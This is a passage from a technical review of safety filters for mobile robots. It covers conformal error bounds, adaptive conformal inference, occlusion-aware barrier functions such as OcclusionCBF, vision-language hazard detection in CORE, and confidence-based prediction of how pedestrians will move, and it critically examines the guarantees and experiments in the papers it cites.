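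Jahanshahi and Chen report that safety in their simulations exceeded 95 per cent, which they attribute to worst-case allowances elsewhere in the method. The simulations drew disturbances at random from within ±0.1, so pushes in opposite directions largely cancelled. The estimator never uses measurements to correct its speed estimate, so a steady push of 0.1, which is within the stated limit, would produce a speed error of 0.5 after 5 seconds, nearly seven times the calibrated bound. The conformal bound covers disturbances like those in the calibration runs, while the rest of the filter is designed for the worst disturbance allowed. The allowance between samples also looks too small for the stated noise, but over 0.02 seconds this changes the bound by at most about 0.01.

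### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

When data are exchangeable, conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average, but the misses may all occur in the same kind of case. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of two groups that make up 90 and 10 per cent of cases. A bound that always holds in the large group and never in the small one has 90 per cent coverage. For a robot, the small group might be a dim corridor. Angelopoulos and Bates add that, in general, no method can guarantee the same coverage for every individual input. A team can calibrate the corridor separately, which takes at least 9 corridor cases for 90 per cent coverage and 99 for 99 per cent. If one case in ten comes from the corridor, getting 99 corridor cases means collecting about 990 in total. Separate calibration works only for groups that the engineers thought of and the robot can recognise.

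Changing the error bound in a safety filter changes how the robot moves, and so which estimation errors it makes. Suppose a team calibrates a camera-based position estimate while the robot drives up to a wall covered in landmarks. The resulting margin keeps the robot further from the wall, where the landmarks look smaller and the estimate is worse, so the bound no longer fits the robot's errors.

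Dixit and colleagues measured this effect by making their planner give ten times more weight to the remaining distance to the goal. Under the baseline, the share of simulated rooms with a misdetection rose from 54 to 64 per cent, against an allowed rate of 15 per cent. Under Perceive With Confidence, it rose from 0 to 2 per cent. Collisions under the baseline fell from 14 to 2 per cent, so collisions can become rarer even when perception gets worse. Part of the baseline's shortfall is unrelated to the planner, because the baseline limits misses per position, whereas the test counts a room as failed after a single miss along the route.

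Perceive With Confidence avoids the problem by scoring the worst position in each room, so the bound holds whichever of those positions the planner visits. This makes the bound more conservative, which accounts for the difference between 0.73 m and 0.02 m. Jahanshahi and Chen instead repeat the calibration with the new filter until the bound stops changing. In their example the commands cancel out of the estimation error, so the errors were the same in every round. The test therefore doesn't show whether the bound would converge for a robot whose commands affect the estimation error. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds an offset to the old threshold to cover the change of policy. This requires a known limit on how much a run's score can change when the robot starts from the same state but follows the new policy.

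Calibrating a safety radius is harder when the obstacles are people, because they react to the robot. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem, in which a new radius changes how the robot behaves, which changes how pedestrians behave, which then requires another radius.

**New sites.** If a fifth of the rooms in a new building are of a kind absent from calibration, and the detector fails in all of them, 90 per cent coverage falls to 72. *When Environments Shift* (2026) makes the general point that a planner cannot simply reuse calibration data from the training environments. The older remedies each need information about the new site. Engineers can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble it, which requires knowing how much more or less often each kind of case occurs there. They can also widen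 the bound to cover every site within a stated statistical distance of the calibration data, but those data don't show how far away the next building is.

### Adjusting the bound while the robot runs

Adaptive conformal inference does without exchangeability. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed it for data whose source changes over time. At each step t the software uses a working miss rate δ_t in place of δ when it picks the bound from the recorded errors. It then observes whether the bound held, sets m_t to 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and updates

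δ_{t+1} = δ_t + η(δ − m_t),

where η is a small step size. A miss lowers the working rate and so widens the bound. Each success narrows it slightly.

The guarantee holds because δ_t can't go far below 0 or above 1. Once it drops below 0, the bound is infinite, so no miss can occur and δ_t rises again. Once it exceeds 1, every step is a miss and it falls. The total change in δ_t over T steps is η times the difference between δT and the number of misses, so the number of misses can never differ from δT by much more than 1/η. With δ = 0.1 and their choice of η = 0.005, the number of misses in T steps is within 181 of T/10, whatever the data.

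Over a million steps, 181 misses are negligible, but a robot can be destroyed within a few hundred steps. Suppose the software checks the bound 50 times a second, and a robot crosses a bright hall where its errors are smaller than any on record. After 1,800 successful checks, or 36 seconds, δ_t has risen from 0.1 to 1 and the bound has shrunk to the smallest recorded error. The robot then enters a dark corridor where its errors are very large. Each miss lowers δ_t by only 0.0045, so about 220 misses can occur in a row before the bound becomes infinite. During those 4.4 seconds, a robot moving at 1 m/s travels 4.4 m while its errors exceed the bound. The miss rate over the whole stretch is 11 per cent, close to the target.

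A larger step size shortens the burst but makes the bound erratic. With η = 0.05, the longest burst is about 22 misses. But three misses in a row from the starting value of 0.1 make the bound infinite for about the next seven checks, and a filter could permit no movement during that time. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock-market volatility, measuring coverage over windows of 500 trading days. Coverage stayed near 90 per cent for Fannie Mae shares through the 2008 financial crisis, while a fixed bound failed. Those windows span about two years, but a robot next to a person needs its bound to hold over much shorter periods.

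The software must also find out whether each bound held. It can do this, at least approximately, for an object's predicted position by comparing the prediction with the next measurement, but it usually has no such check for the robot's own position. The method therefore suits errors in predicted motion better than errors in the state estimate.

Robotics researchers have adopted it mainly for such predictions:

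- *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) adjusts the threshold at which a filter takes over from the nominal controller. It compares the learned safety value of the current state with the value after the next observation. The guarantee limits the average rate of actions that the learned value function classes as unsafe, so it doesn't cover a harmful state that the function wrongly classes as safe.
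- *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) calibrates the error of a learned motion model. A predictive filter needs a margin that holds along its whole planned path, because model errors add up, so the method calibrates over several steps at once. Its safety result is asymptotic, which leaves the first minutes of operation open.
- *Neural Barriers* (2026) shows the pattern in an experiment. Coverage was too low at the start and approached its target only as data accumulated. The researchers deal with this by training the first model on enough data beforehand.

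A miss rate, like a chance constraint, does not measure how far an error exceeds the bound. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) therefore regulates the cost of violations as well as their frequency.

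## People and hazards missing from the robot's picture of the scene

Premise 3 of the guarantee first requires the filter's picture of the surroundings to include every hazard. Margins can't make up for a missing hazard, because the software adds them only around obstacles already in that picture. Suppose a robot moves at 2 m/s, reacts in 0.3 s, brakes at 2 m/s² and keeps an extra 0.4 m from every detected obstacle. If a person steps out 1 m ahead, the robot hits them at about 1.5 m/s, and doubling the margin would not change the impact speed. Even the calibrated enlargement of Dixit and colleagues covers a missed chair only if the box around another chair grows far enough to reach it.

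A hazard can be missing because something hides it from the sensors, because the detection software overlooks it in plain view, or because the software detects it but doesn't treat it as dangerous.

### How fast a robot can approach a blind corner

A robot that can see only as far as a corner must be able to stop within the distance it can see. Let D be that distance, t the delay before braking, b the braking rate and w the speed at which a hidden person might walk towards the robot. At speed v the robot travels vt + v²/(2b) before it stops. This takes t + v/b seconds, and the person keeps walking throughout. The speed is safe if

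vt + v²/(2b) + w(t + v/b) ≤ D.

A robot that can see 3 m ahead, has a delay of 0.3 s and brakes at 2 m/s² can safely drive at up to about 2.9 m/s if a hidden person stands still, but only about 1.7 m/s if the person walks towards it at 1.5 m/s. The table gives the highest safe speed for other cases with the same delay and braking.

| Distance the robot can see (m) | Person stands still (m/s) | Person walks at 1.5 m/s (m/s) | Person runs at 3 m/s (m/s) |
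|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 4.3 | 3.1 | 2.2 |

If designers expect people to stand still and so let a robot drive at 2.9 m/s, it will be moving at about 2.1 m/s when it reaches a walking person. The rule also counts a stopped robot as safe, although a person could walk into it.

Published filters apply similar rules to sensor range. Derajić requires a detection range that allows for the combined closing speed of the robot and the obstacle, and notes that occlusion breaks this condition because an obstacle can appear well inside the range. *SEAMLiS* (2026), a method for teams of exploring robots with a limited view, requires a range of at least the safety radius plus the braking distance. That formula has no term for an approaching obstacle, so it corresponds to the first column of speeds in the table. The method also filters the direction the robot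 faces. It passes the nominal turning command only if it can show that switching to a backup turn later would still keep the robot's path in view.

### Where a hidden person could be

Occlusion has already contributed to road accidents. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) cites three collisions that the driverless-car company Waymo reported between October 2023 and April 2024. A bus, a delivery truck and a stopped SUV had hidden the other road users from view.

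To handle manoeuvres more complicated than stopping in a straight line, a filter needs the reachable set of a hidden person, meaning every place the person could get to within a given time. The software assumes that a person may be anywhere in the region the sensors can't see, including at its edge. After s seconds, a person who walks at up to speed w could be anywhere within a distance ws of that region. If a shelf hides an aisle and people walk at up to 1.5 m/s, the set extends 1.5 m out of the aisle after one second and 3 m after two. The robot may cross the mouth of the aisle if, at every moment of its manoeuvre, it is outside the set for that moment.

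Earlier views can narrow down where a hidden person could be. If the robot saw the whole aisle empty one second ago, anyone there now must have entered since, and can be at most 1.5 m from where they came in. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) applies this idea to traffic. It keeps a possible hidden vehicle only if that vehicle could have stayed out of view in several earlier frames, given how its type moves. This reduces needless caution, but it depends on correct detections in the earlier frames. If the detector missed a person in the aisle one second ago, the software now treats most of the aisle as empty although the robot can't see it.

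### OcclusionCBF

A filter can check a prepared manoeuvre against these growing sets. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *OcclusionCBF*, extend the backup CBF in this way. Each time new observations arrive, the software encloses every hidden region in a polygon. It then moves each edge of the polygon outwards by ws + r, where the radius r allows for the sizes of the robot and the obstacle, errors in their positions and any extra clearance. For a robot at position p, the margin at one edge is

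a·p − c − r − ws,

where a is the unit vector that points out of the polygon at that edge and c is the edge's original position along a. The robot is outside the polygon if the largest of these margins is at least zero. The filter uses a smooth approximation that never exceeds the largest margin.

The filter accepts the robot's current state if it passes two tests:

- **Backup rollout.** The software simulates the backup policy for T seconds, and the simulated robot must stay outside the set for each moment.
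- **Terminal set.** At the end of the rollout, the robot must be in a state from which the backup policy would keep it safe until the next observation, however late that comes.

The filter needs a terminal set because the region where a hidden person could be keeps growing after T seconds and will eventually include a robot that has stopped. At the edge of the terminal set, the backup policy therefore has to retreat at least as fast as a hidden person could advance.

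As long as no new observation arrives, the proof that the filter always has a permitted command goes as follows:

1. Take a state that passes both tests and consider the command from the backup policy. While the robot follows the backup policy, its predicted position at any fixed clock time, say 12:00:03, stays the same.
2. The predicted set for 12:00:03 doesn't grow either, because the original prediction already allowed for the person's movement up to then. The margin at that time can't shrink, so the backup command satisfies the barrier condition.
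3. The definition of the terminal set ensures that the backup command satisfies the terminal condition as well. The quadratic program therefore has at least one solution.
4. Whichever permitted command the filter picks, the barrier conditions keep every margin at zero or above. The terminal set guarantees a non-negative margin for each new moment that enters the T-second window.
5. The robot therefore still passes both tests an instant later, and the argument repeats.

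New observations can invalidate this argument. A passing trolley can create a hidden region right beside the robot, and the robot's state may fail the tests for that region even though it passed the earlier tests a moment before. The theorem requires the state to pass again after every update but doesn't prove that it will.

Kim and colleagues simulated robots with a top speed of 1 m/s visiting a series of points in a 30 m square among moving obstacles. They tested every method on the same 100 random layouts for each type of robot and number of obstacles. OcclusionCBF succeeded more often than the five other methods at every density. It succeeded in 86 per cent of runs with 30 obstacles and a robot that steers like a wheeled vehicle, and in 70 per cent with 50 obstacles and a robot with limited acceleration. OcclusionCBF took between 1.6 and 4.5 ms per step, whereas the planners that allow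 for hidden obstacles took between 7 and 187 ms. The slowest of these, OA-MPC, assumes that the objects blocking the view stand still, but they moved in the test.

All other runs ended in a collision or in a filter with no permitted command. The theorem rules out both outcomes, so its conditions can't all have held in those runs. The benchmark's design violates at least one of these conditions. For the robot with limited acceleration, the terminal set is every position at least 0.5 m outside the predicted set, at any speed. A robot that reaches this distance while moving towards the predicted set at 1 m/s needs one second and the whole 0.5 m to stop, and the predicted set spreads by another metre in that second. The program also checks the rollout only at sampled moments. A variant that could relax the terminal condition did better in crowded scenes, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

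In a hardware test, a TurtleBot 4 crossed the path of a smaller robot that came from behind a wall. With an ordinary CBF filter, which considers only detected obstacles, the TurtleBot reacted too late and collided. With OcclusionCBF, it steered away from the hidden region before detecting the other robot and reached its goal. The paper doesn't report how many times the test was repeated, so this is a demonstration of one scenario.

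### Planning for an empty road and a hidden car

Nyberg and colleagues account for hidden obstacles in the planner itself, rather than using a filter to correct a controller that ignores them. Every 0.2 s, their planner for automated vehicles grows a tree of possible trajectories, extending a trajectory only if it meets two conditions. Under the "hope" condition, the trajectory must avoid the predicted positions of visible vehicles, assuming that nothing emerges from the hidden area. Under the "prepare" condition, the vehicle must be able to brake to a stop from the end of the trajectory without hitting anything, wherever visible and hidden vehicles could have moved by then. The planner ranks the remaining trajectories using only the hope case, so possible hidden vehicles don't affect the ranking, but the vehicle can still stop if one appears. If no trajectory remains, the vehicle follows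 the braking manoeuvre that the planner verified in the previous cycle.

The researchers simulated a vehicle that approached the crest of a hill at 14 m/s, with a target speed of 15 m/s and maximum braking of 5 m/s². The hill reduced its view from 50 m to 15 m. By the sight-distance rule, it must slow to about 11.3 m/s to be able to stop for a stationary car just out of view. The simulation compared three versions of the planner:

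- Without any allowance for hidden vehicles, it kept close to its target speed and could not stop in time for a stationary car behind the crest.
- With a safety filter added, it changed nothing for two seconds and then braked hard, whether or not a car was there. If the road was empty, it accelerated sharply until the filter intervened again.
- With both conditions inside the planner, it slowed down early, did not need the filter, and could still stop for the car.

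The middle version gives reason for caution about adding a filter to a controller that ignores hidden areas, but the experiment covers only one lane and one hill. An advantage of a filter such as OcclusionCBF is that it works with any nominal controller, including a learned policy that engineers can't easily modify.

Both methods depend on what the designers assume about hidden people and vehicles. OcclusionCBF needs an assumed top speed for them, which the benchmark set at 1 m/s. Many people walk faster than that, and a robot limited to 1 m/s cannot outrun someone walking at 1.5 m/s, so no terminal set based on retreat would exist for that person. Nyberg and colleagues assume that hidden vehicles travel in the direction of the lane at 0 to 20 m/s, which leaves out a car driving the wrong way. More generally, their guarantee covers only hidden road users who obey the traffic rules.

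Designers must also mark which unseen spaces people can come out of. The space behind a wall is out of sight, and if the set of places a hidden person could reach grows equally in all directions, it passes through the wall. The robot would then avoid every wall in the building. If the software treats a closed door as part of the wall, the safety guarantee does not cover a person who opens it.

A probabilistic model can weigh possible movements by how likely they are instead of preparing for all of them. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) does this for pedestrians hidden from a vehicle, assuming limits on how fast they can move. According to the paper, this gives no absolute guarantee, and the experiments were idealised simulations.

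### In view but not detected

Every occlusion method above treats the visible area as free of undetected people. Nyberg and colleagues explicitly assume that the vehicle detects and tracks everything within its line of sight. Real detectors are less reliable at finding people who are distant, small or partly hidden.

A filter can allow for a limited sensing range. In *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering*, Smaili and Berkane (2025) point out that an ordinary control barrier function filter needs the value and slope of the barrier function h everywhere, even for obstacles too far away to sense. They apply the barrier condition only where h is below a threshold δ that represents the sensing range. Their first filter multiplies the condition by a function that falls smoothly from 1 near the obstacle to 0 at δ. But multiplying an inequality by a positive number doesn't change which commands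 satisfy it, so this filter switches on abruptly at δ. Their second filter scales the correction to the command instead, and switches on smoothly.

The guarantee still holds because Nagumo's theorem concerns only the boundary of the safe set, where the gate is fully open. But the proof does not limit the commands. Suppose the robot on the rail senses the line from 1 m away and has a desired speed of 2 m/s. With α(h) = h, the second filter would allow 1.25 m/s at the halfway point, where an ordinary filter allows 0.5 m/s, and would require braking at up to about 3.6 m/s² during the approach. A robot that can brake at only 2 m/s² would cross the line. For such a robot, δ must be at least the stopping distance. Smaili and Berkane tested the second filter only in simulation.

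A sensing range doesn't help when the detector misses a person inside it. Nyberg and colleagues suggest, as future work, applying occlusion methods to this problem by shrinking the field of view a little, so that the filter treats part of the visible area as hidden. The filter would then count as seen only the area where the detector is dependable. The guarantee would hold only if every missed person were in the part treated as hidden.

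Checking a scene repeatedly makes a robot less likely to miss a hazard, but helps less when the detector's errors are correlated. A detector that finds a hazard 85 per cent of the time misses it three times in a row in only 0.3 per cent of cases if its errors are independent, but in up to 15 per cent if the same glare or unusual shape affects every check.

Ravichandran and colleagues turn this into a bound for CORE, a filter that finds hazards with a vision-language model (a neural network that takes in images and text and answers in text). Their theorem requires the robot to take enough looks as it moves to keep the expected value of 1/(r + ℓ) below a limit, where r is the distance from the robot to the nearest undetected unsafe region and ℓ is a positive constant. Ville's inequality then bounds the probability that the robot ever reaches such a region. To allow for repeated misses, they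 set aside part of the permitted risk for scenes in which the model never finds the hazard, and assume a cautious detection rate in the others. For a total risk of 10 per cent, they set aside a third of that, which allows about one such scene in thirty.

The guarantee holds only if these figures are right. They were calibrated on 100 test images, in which the model marked unsafe regions correctly 85 per cent of the time. This test measures how often the model misses a hazard in one image, but gives little information about how often it misses the same hazard in every look. The model is also slow, taking 4.4 seconds per answer on average. The calculation starts from a known safe radius of 4 m, so the robot can't drive faster than about 0.3 m/s if it is to take three looks over that distance.

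### Detected but not recognised as dangerous

A wet-floor sign is a small obstacle that a robot can easily detect and drive around. The danger is the floor next to it, which looks clear to a filter that knows only about shapes and distances. CORE uses the vision-language model to find such dangers without a map or a list of rules for the site. It works in these steps:

- The model receives a camera image and general instructions, and names the safe and unsafe regions with four operators. ON marks a surface meant for travel, NEAR an object to avoid hitting, AROUND the area surrounding an object, and BETWEEN the area enclosed by several objects, such as a line of cones.
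- A segmentation network finds the pixels that belong to each named object. The software widens the outline for AROUND and fills in the space between the objects for BETWEEN.
- A depth camera projects the pixels onto a floor grid with cells of 0.2 m. A cell counts as safe if at least half of the points recorded in it so far were safe.
- The function h is the distance to the edge of the safe cells, and an ordinary CBF filter enforces it.

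Two of these choices weaken the protection. The software widens the outline by a fixed number of pixels, so the buffer around a sign is about twice as wide on the floor when the robot sees the sign from 6 m as when it sees it from 3 m. The grid also counts all points recorded so far, so an early mistake persists. If the software marks the floor by a sign as safe in two images and unsafe in the next, with equal numbers of points each time, two thirds of the points are still marked safe and the robot may drive there.

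Ravichandran and colleagues tested CORE in simulated warehouses, hospitals and residential streets. The nominal controller tried to enter a dangerous or unsuitable area in six of the 12 tasks, and its route was acceptable in the other six. They ran each task five times. The table shows how often the filter prevented unsafe behaviour or allowed safe behaviour.

| Filter | Unsafe tasks (%) | Safe tasks (%) |
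|---|---|---|
| CORE | 93.3 | 96.6 |
| CORE with correct rules supplied by people | 96.6 | 100 |
| Rules written by a language model before the run | 16.6 | 93.3 |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 0 | 100 |

The filter that only avoids obstacles failed in every unsafe task because the researchers had designed the tasks so that avoiding obstacles was not enough. CORE's 93 per cent means 28 of 30 runs, which is consistent with the promised 90 per cent but also with a true rate as low as about 80 per cent. CORE prevented the unsafe behaviour in 13 of 15 laboratory runs with a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot.

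Failures came from errors in both recognizing and locating hazards. In one hospital run, the model listed a rubbish bin and a table as obstacles but overlooked the wet-floor sign, so the filter had no constraint to enforce for the wet floor. In other cases, the model found the hazard in a later image, too late to prevent the unsafe behaviour. On the real robot, most failures came from marking hazards in the wrong place or misidentifying objects. Noise in the depth measurements also produced false obstacles that blocked safe routes.

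The slow answers limit CORE to mostly stationary hazards. A forklift moving at 2 m/s travels nearly 9 m in 4.4 seconds. The filter's robot model also allows instant changes in speed, so it doesn't include braking distance.

Some hazards arise only from later events. For example, a loose ceiling light becomes an obstacle to a robot on the floor only when it falls. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (Kim, Fradi and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to predict such events. For the light, the vision-language model estimates the interval in which it may come loose, and a simple model of falling objects uses this interval to compute possible paths. For a stack of blocks hit by a rolling ball, and for toppling dominoes, the vision-language model predicts the objects' positions directly. Conformal prediction uses 1,000 calibration runs to bound the error in these positions, and the filter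 checks a braking manoeuvre against the predicted positions in the same way as OcclusionCBF.

In 150 simulated runs with a four-legged robot, the method avoided collisions 99.3 per cent of the time. A backup control barrier function (CBF) that used only the current positions of objects did so 43.3 per cent of the time, and an ordinary CBF 20 per cent. In one run, the robot began braking almost three seconds before a ceiling light fell, waited, and then walked around the debris.

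The comparison heavily favours prediction because the other two filters ignored an object until its lowest point was within 0.55 m of the floor. A light that falls from 2.5 m reaches that height less than a tenth of a second before it lands. A run also counted as safe if the robot stopped and never reached its goal, and the paper doesn't report how often the robot completed its task, so the results don't show how often caution kept it from finishing. The conformal margin made little difference, since the method was safe in 149 runs with it and 148 without it.

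Kim and colleagues limit their safety claim to a list of objects that the designers specify separately from the model's predictions. An object not on the list has no effect on the filter. The claim also excludes motion that the robot causes, such as knocking over a stack. If the model returns no valid prediction for a listed object, the software treats the entire floor as occupied, and the robot makes an emergency response once no earlier prediction remains valid.

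## Predicting how people will move

Premise 3 also requires every person the robot has detected to move as the filter's model predicts. The model can allow for everything a person could physically do, but then the robot must avoid a large area of the floor. It can instead forecast what the person will probably do, though the forecast can be wrong.

### The size of a prediction

Suppose a person is walking at 1.5 m/s, the fastest anyone can walk. The worst-case reachable set is a circle around the person whose radius grows by 1.5 m every second. Suppose a learned forecast instead predicts that the person will carry straight on, with an estimated error of 0.2 m for every second ahead. The forecast's figures are invented, but the table shows what happens when such a forecast is wrong.

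| | After 1 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| Radius of the worst-case set (m) | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Area of the worst-case set (m²) | 7.1 | 64 |
| Radius of the forecast region (m) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Area of the forecast region (m²) | 0.13 | 1.1 |
| Forecast error if the person turns by 30° (m) | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Forecast error if the person stops (m) | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Forecast error if the person turns by 90° (m) | 2.1 | 6.4 |

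The forecast leaves the robot far more room than the worst-case set, but if the person turns by 30°, they end up almost four times as far from the predicted position as the stated error allows. The worst-case set includes every such movement, so it restricts the robot more. Under the sight-distance rule for blind corners, a robot that moves at 2 m/s, reacts in 0.3 s and brakes at 2 m/s² must start braking about 3.6 m from anyone ahead, even someone walking away.

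Söderlund, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes*, made reachable sets smaller by sorting recorded walks by behaviour and computing a separate set for each kind. *Pedestrian Motion Prediction Using Transformer-based Behavior Clustering and Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2024) sorts the walks with a neural network. At a road crossing, its sets fitted best for people who crossed illegally, while sets from hand-sorted walks fitted best for people who crossed legally. A set computed for one kind of behaviour is only useful if the software correctly assigns the person to that kind.

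### Measuring how well the model fits the person

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, keep the forecast but widen it when the person stops behaving as the model expects. They model the person as approximately rational, which means more likely to choose actions that serve a goal. If x is the person's position and u is the next step, the probability of that step is

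P(u | x; β) = e^(βQ(x, u)) / (the sum of e^(βQ(x, u′)) over all possible steps u′).

Q is the value of a step to the person. For someone walking to a known place g, Q(x, u) = −‖u‖ − ‖x + u − g‖, the negative of the step's length plus the distance left after it. The coefficient β sets how strongly value affects the person's choice. At β = 0 every step is equally likely, and at a very large β the person nearly always takes the best one. Economists and psychologists interpret β as the person's rationality, while Fisac and colleagues interpret it as how well the robot's model explains the person's behavior, since the person may have good reasons that the model leaves out.

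Suppose the person is 3 m from the goal and takes steps of 1 m in one of four directions. The formula gives:

| β | Towards the goal (%) | Left (%) | Right (%) | Away (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 26 | 25 | 25 | 24 |
| 1 | 57 | 18 | 18 | 8 |
| 10 | 99.998 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0000002 |

The software assigns a probability to each of about ten values of β and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. After each observed step, it multiplies each value's probability by the probability that value gave to the step, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, if the only values are 0.05 and 10 and both start out equally likely, one step towards the goal raises the probability of β = 10 to 79 per cent. If the person then steps sideways, it drops to about 0.01 per cent, and the forecast spreads almost evenly in all directions. Regaining the lost confidence takes about seven steps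 towards the goal. Between observations, the real method also moves the probabilities slightly back towards an even spread, so old evidence gradually counts for less.

Repeating the calculation step by step gives the probability that the person will be at each place on the floor at each future moment. The planner then rejects any point on a candidate path where the probability of a collision is above 1 per cent. It assumes the robot will deviate from the path by the worst-case amount, using a reachability calculation done in advance.

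Fisac and colleagues approximate the risk of a whole path by the highest risk at any one moment. They acknowledge that this is optimistic, since it is never more than the true total, and rely on frequent replanning to compensate.

For the experiment, 16 people each walked in three settings while motion capture recorded them. The researchers replayed the 48 walks to a simulated quadcopter that had to fly to a goal at no more than 0.25 m/s, a quarter of the assumed walking speed. They compared the method with fixed values of β = 0.05 and β = 10:

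- When people walked straight to a goal that the robot knew, all three versions were about equally safe.
- When people walked around a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about, the adaptive version nearly always kept a safe distance, while both fixed versions came closer to the person. It also reached its goal sooner.
- When people walked to two known goals and then to an unknown one, the distances were similar, but the adaptive version was several seconds faster.

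The method can adjust its forecast only after a person moves unexpectedly. If someone walks straight towards a known goal for several seconds and then turns suddenly, the forecast is narrowest just before the turn. The researchers also assumed that the person doesn't react to the robot, and people in replayed recordings can't react to it.

### Reachable sets that update while the robot runs

A Bayesian forecast can be wrong, even when its probabilities are up to date, if the person's true goal isn't one of the goals in the model. In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019) simulated a person who walked exactly between the two goals in the robot's model. The Bayesian forecast gave too little probability to the places straight ahead of the person, and the robot collided with them.

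Their remedy uses the model only to discard actions whose probability is below a threshold, and it treats the rest as equally possible. It then computes every place the person could reach, tracking how the robot's belief would change along the way. Walking straight ahead was likely enough to be kept, and the robot went around the person safely. The team reproduced the scenario with a TurtleBot and a real person but gave no counts. The predicted positions include the person's true position only if the threshold keeps every action the person takes.

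The same calculation shows how long a robot may have to wait before it can rely on a forecast. In one example, the robot starts with a 10 per cent belief that a person is walking straight rather than wandering at random. If the person is walking straight, the belief takes between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to reach 90 per cent, depending on how far they stray from the line, and the robot has to plan for both possibilities until then.

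*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) applies the idea to Trajectron++, a neural network that forecasts traffic. Trajectron++ predicts a Gaussian distribution over a driver's steering and acceleration, and the method divides the variance by β, which ranges from 1 for full confidence to 0.03 for the lowest. A second network, trained in advance, then returns the matching reachable set in about 4 milliseconds.

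Two tests used scenes that are rare in the network's training data, with the robot car approaching a junction at 21 m/s. In the first, another driver made a U-turn from the wrong lane. With the confidence estimate, the robot car detected the danger 52 m before the stop line and could stop by braking at 4.2 m/s². Without it, the car detected the danger only 10 m before the line and collided, since stopping would have taken 22 m even at 10 m/s². Both outcomes were the same in the second scene, where another driver ran a stop sign.

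The researchers chose these two scenes and tuned the lowest β by hand on both. The reachable sets also don't cover everything the driver could do. For each control, the method keeps only the middle 7.5 per cent of the predicted distribution. At the lowest confidence, this widens to a range that holds about 41 per cent of the original distribution, so a driver can go outside it without doing anything unusual under the network's prediction. The calculation partly compensates by assuming the driver may hold the most extreme remaining control for the full three seconds.

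### When people react to the robot

None of these methods account for how the robot's own movement affects people. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem, in which each new margin changes how people move. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) calls the resulting change in the data an endogenous distribution shift.

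Repeating the calibration helps only if the margin changes less each time. Suppose people sidestep a robot that comes close and the forecast misses the sidestep, so that a robot with margin q measures errors of up to 0.8 − 0.5q metres. If the robot starts without a margin, successive calibrations set the margin to 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 m, and it settles at 0.53 m. If people react more strongly, so that the errors are up to 1.2 − 1.2q metres, the margin jumps between 1.2 m and zero forever. Each new margin then fits the robot's behaviour before the update but not after it. Binny gives conditions under which the process converges. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that such convergence doesn't guarantee coverage after each update.

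Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, run this loop inside the robot's planner, with simulated people:

1. The planner makes a plan that treats the forecast as exact.
2. A crowd simulator plays out several episodes in which the robot follows that plan and people react to it.
3. Conformal prediction sets a margin for each future time step from the forecast errors in those episodes.
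4. The planner makes a new plan with these margins, and steps 2 to 4 repeat a set number of times or until the plan stops changing.

The researchers compared it with a margin calibrated beforehand on crowds without a robot, two versions of adaptive conformal prediction, and ORCA, a standard rule that has each agent steer to avoid the others. The table gives the results of 100 simulated runs among ten people. Coverage is the share of cases in which a person stayed within the margin for the whole 1.25-second forecast.

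| Method | Reached goal without collision (%) | Coverage (%) | Time to goal (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 99 | – | 17.5 |
| Margin calibrated without a robot | 99 | 85 | 11.4 |
| Adaptive, averaged over people | 99 | 89 | 11.6 |
| Adaptive, worst person | 98 | 91 | 11.7 |
| Interaction-aware, three rounds | 98 | 93 | 11.1 |

Calibrating without the robot lowered coverage, as the researchers had expected, but coverage stayed well above the promised 75 per cent, and the robot collided no more often. When the robot replanned every quarter of a second, the adaptive version for the worst person had higher coverage than the interaction-aware method (96 against 90 per cent), but the robot took longer to reach the goal.

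The theorem is much weaker than these results. For N people and T time steps, it guarantees a collision-free plan with probability at least 1 − αNT, where α is the miss rate allowed for one person at one step. With the experiment's values of α = 0.05, N = 10 and T = 5, the bound is −1.5, so the theorem guarantees nothing. A 95 per cent guarantee would need α = 0.001.

### CoCoNav and its long-run bound

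Planners that treat the margin around each person as a hard limit often find no permitted path in a crowd. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the planner violate the margins with a penalty and checks the finished plan separately. If the plan keeps clear of every margin, the robot executes its first command and replans. If not, the software checks a short list of prepared manoeuvres, such as slowing down or turning while braking. If none of these passes, the robot brakes anyway and records that it had no certified action.

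The margins adapt as the robot runs, with a separate one for each number of steps ahead. They grow when recent forecasts have missed more often than the target rate δ, and become infinite when the surplus of misses gets too large. The theorem says that over T steps

share of steps with too little clearance ≤ δ + r_T + share of steps with an untracked person + share of steps with no certified action.

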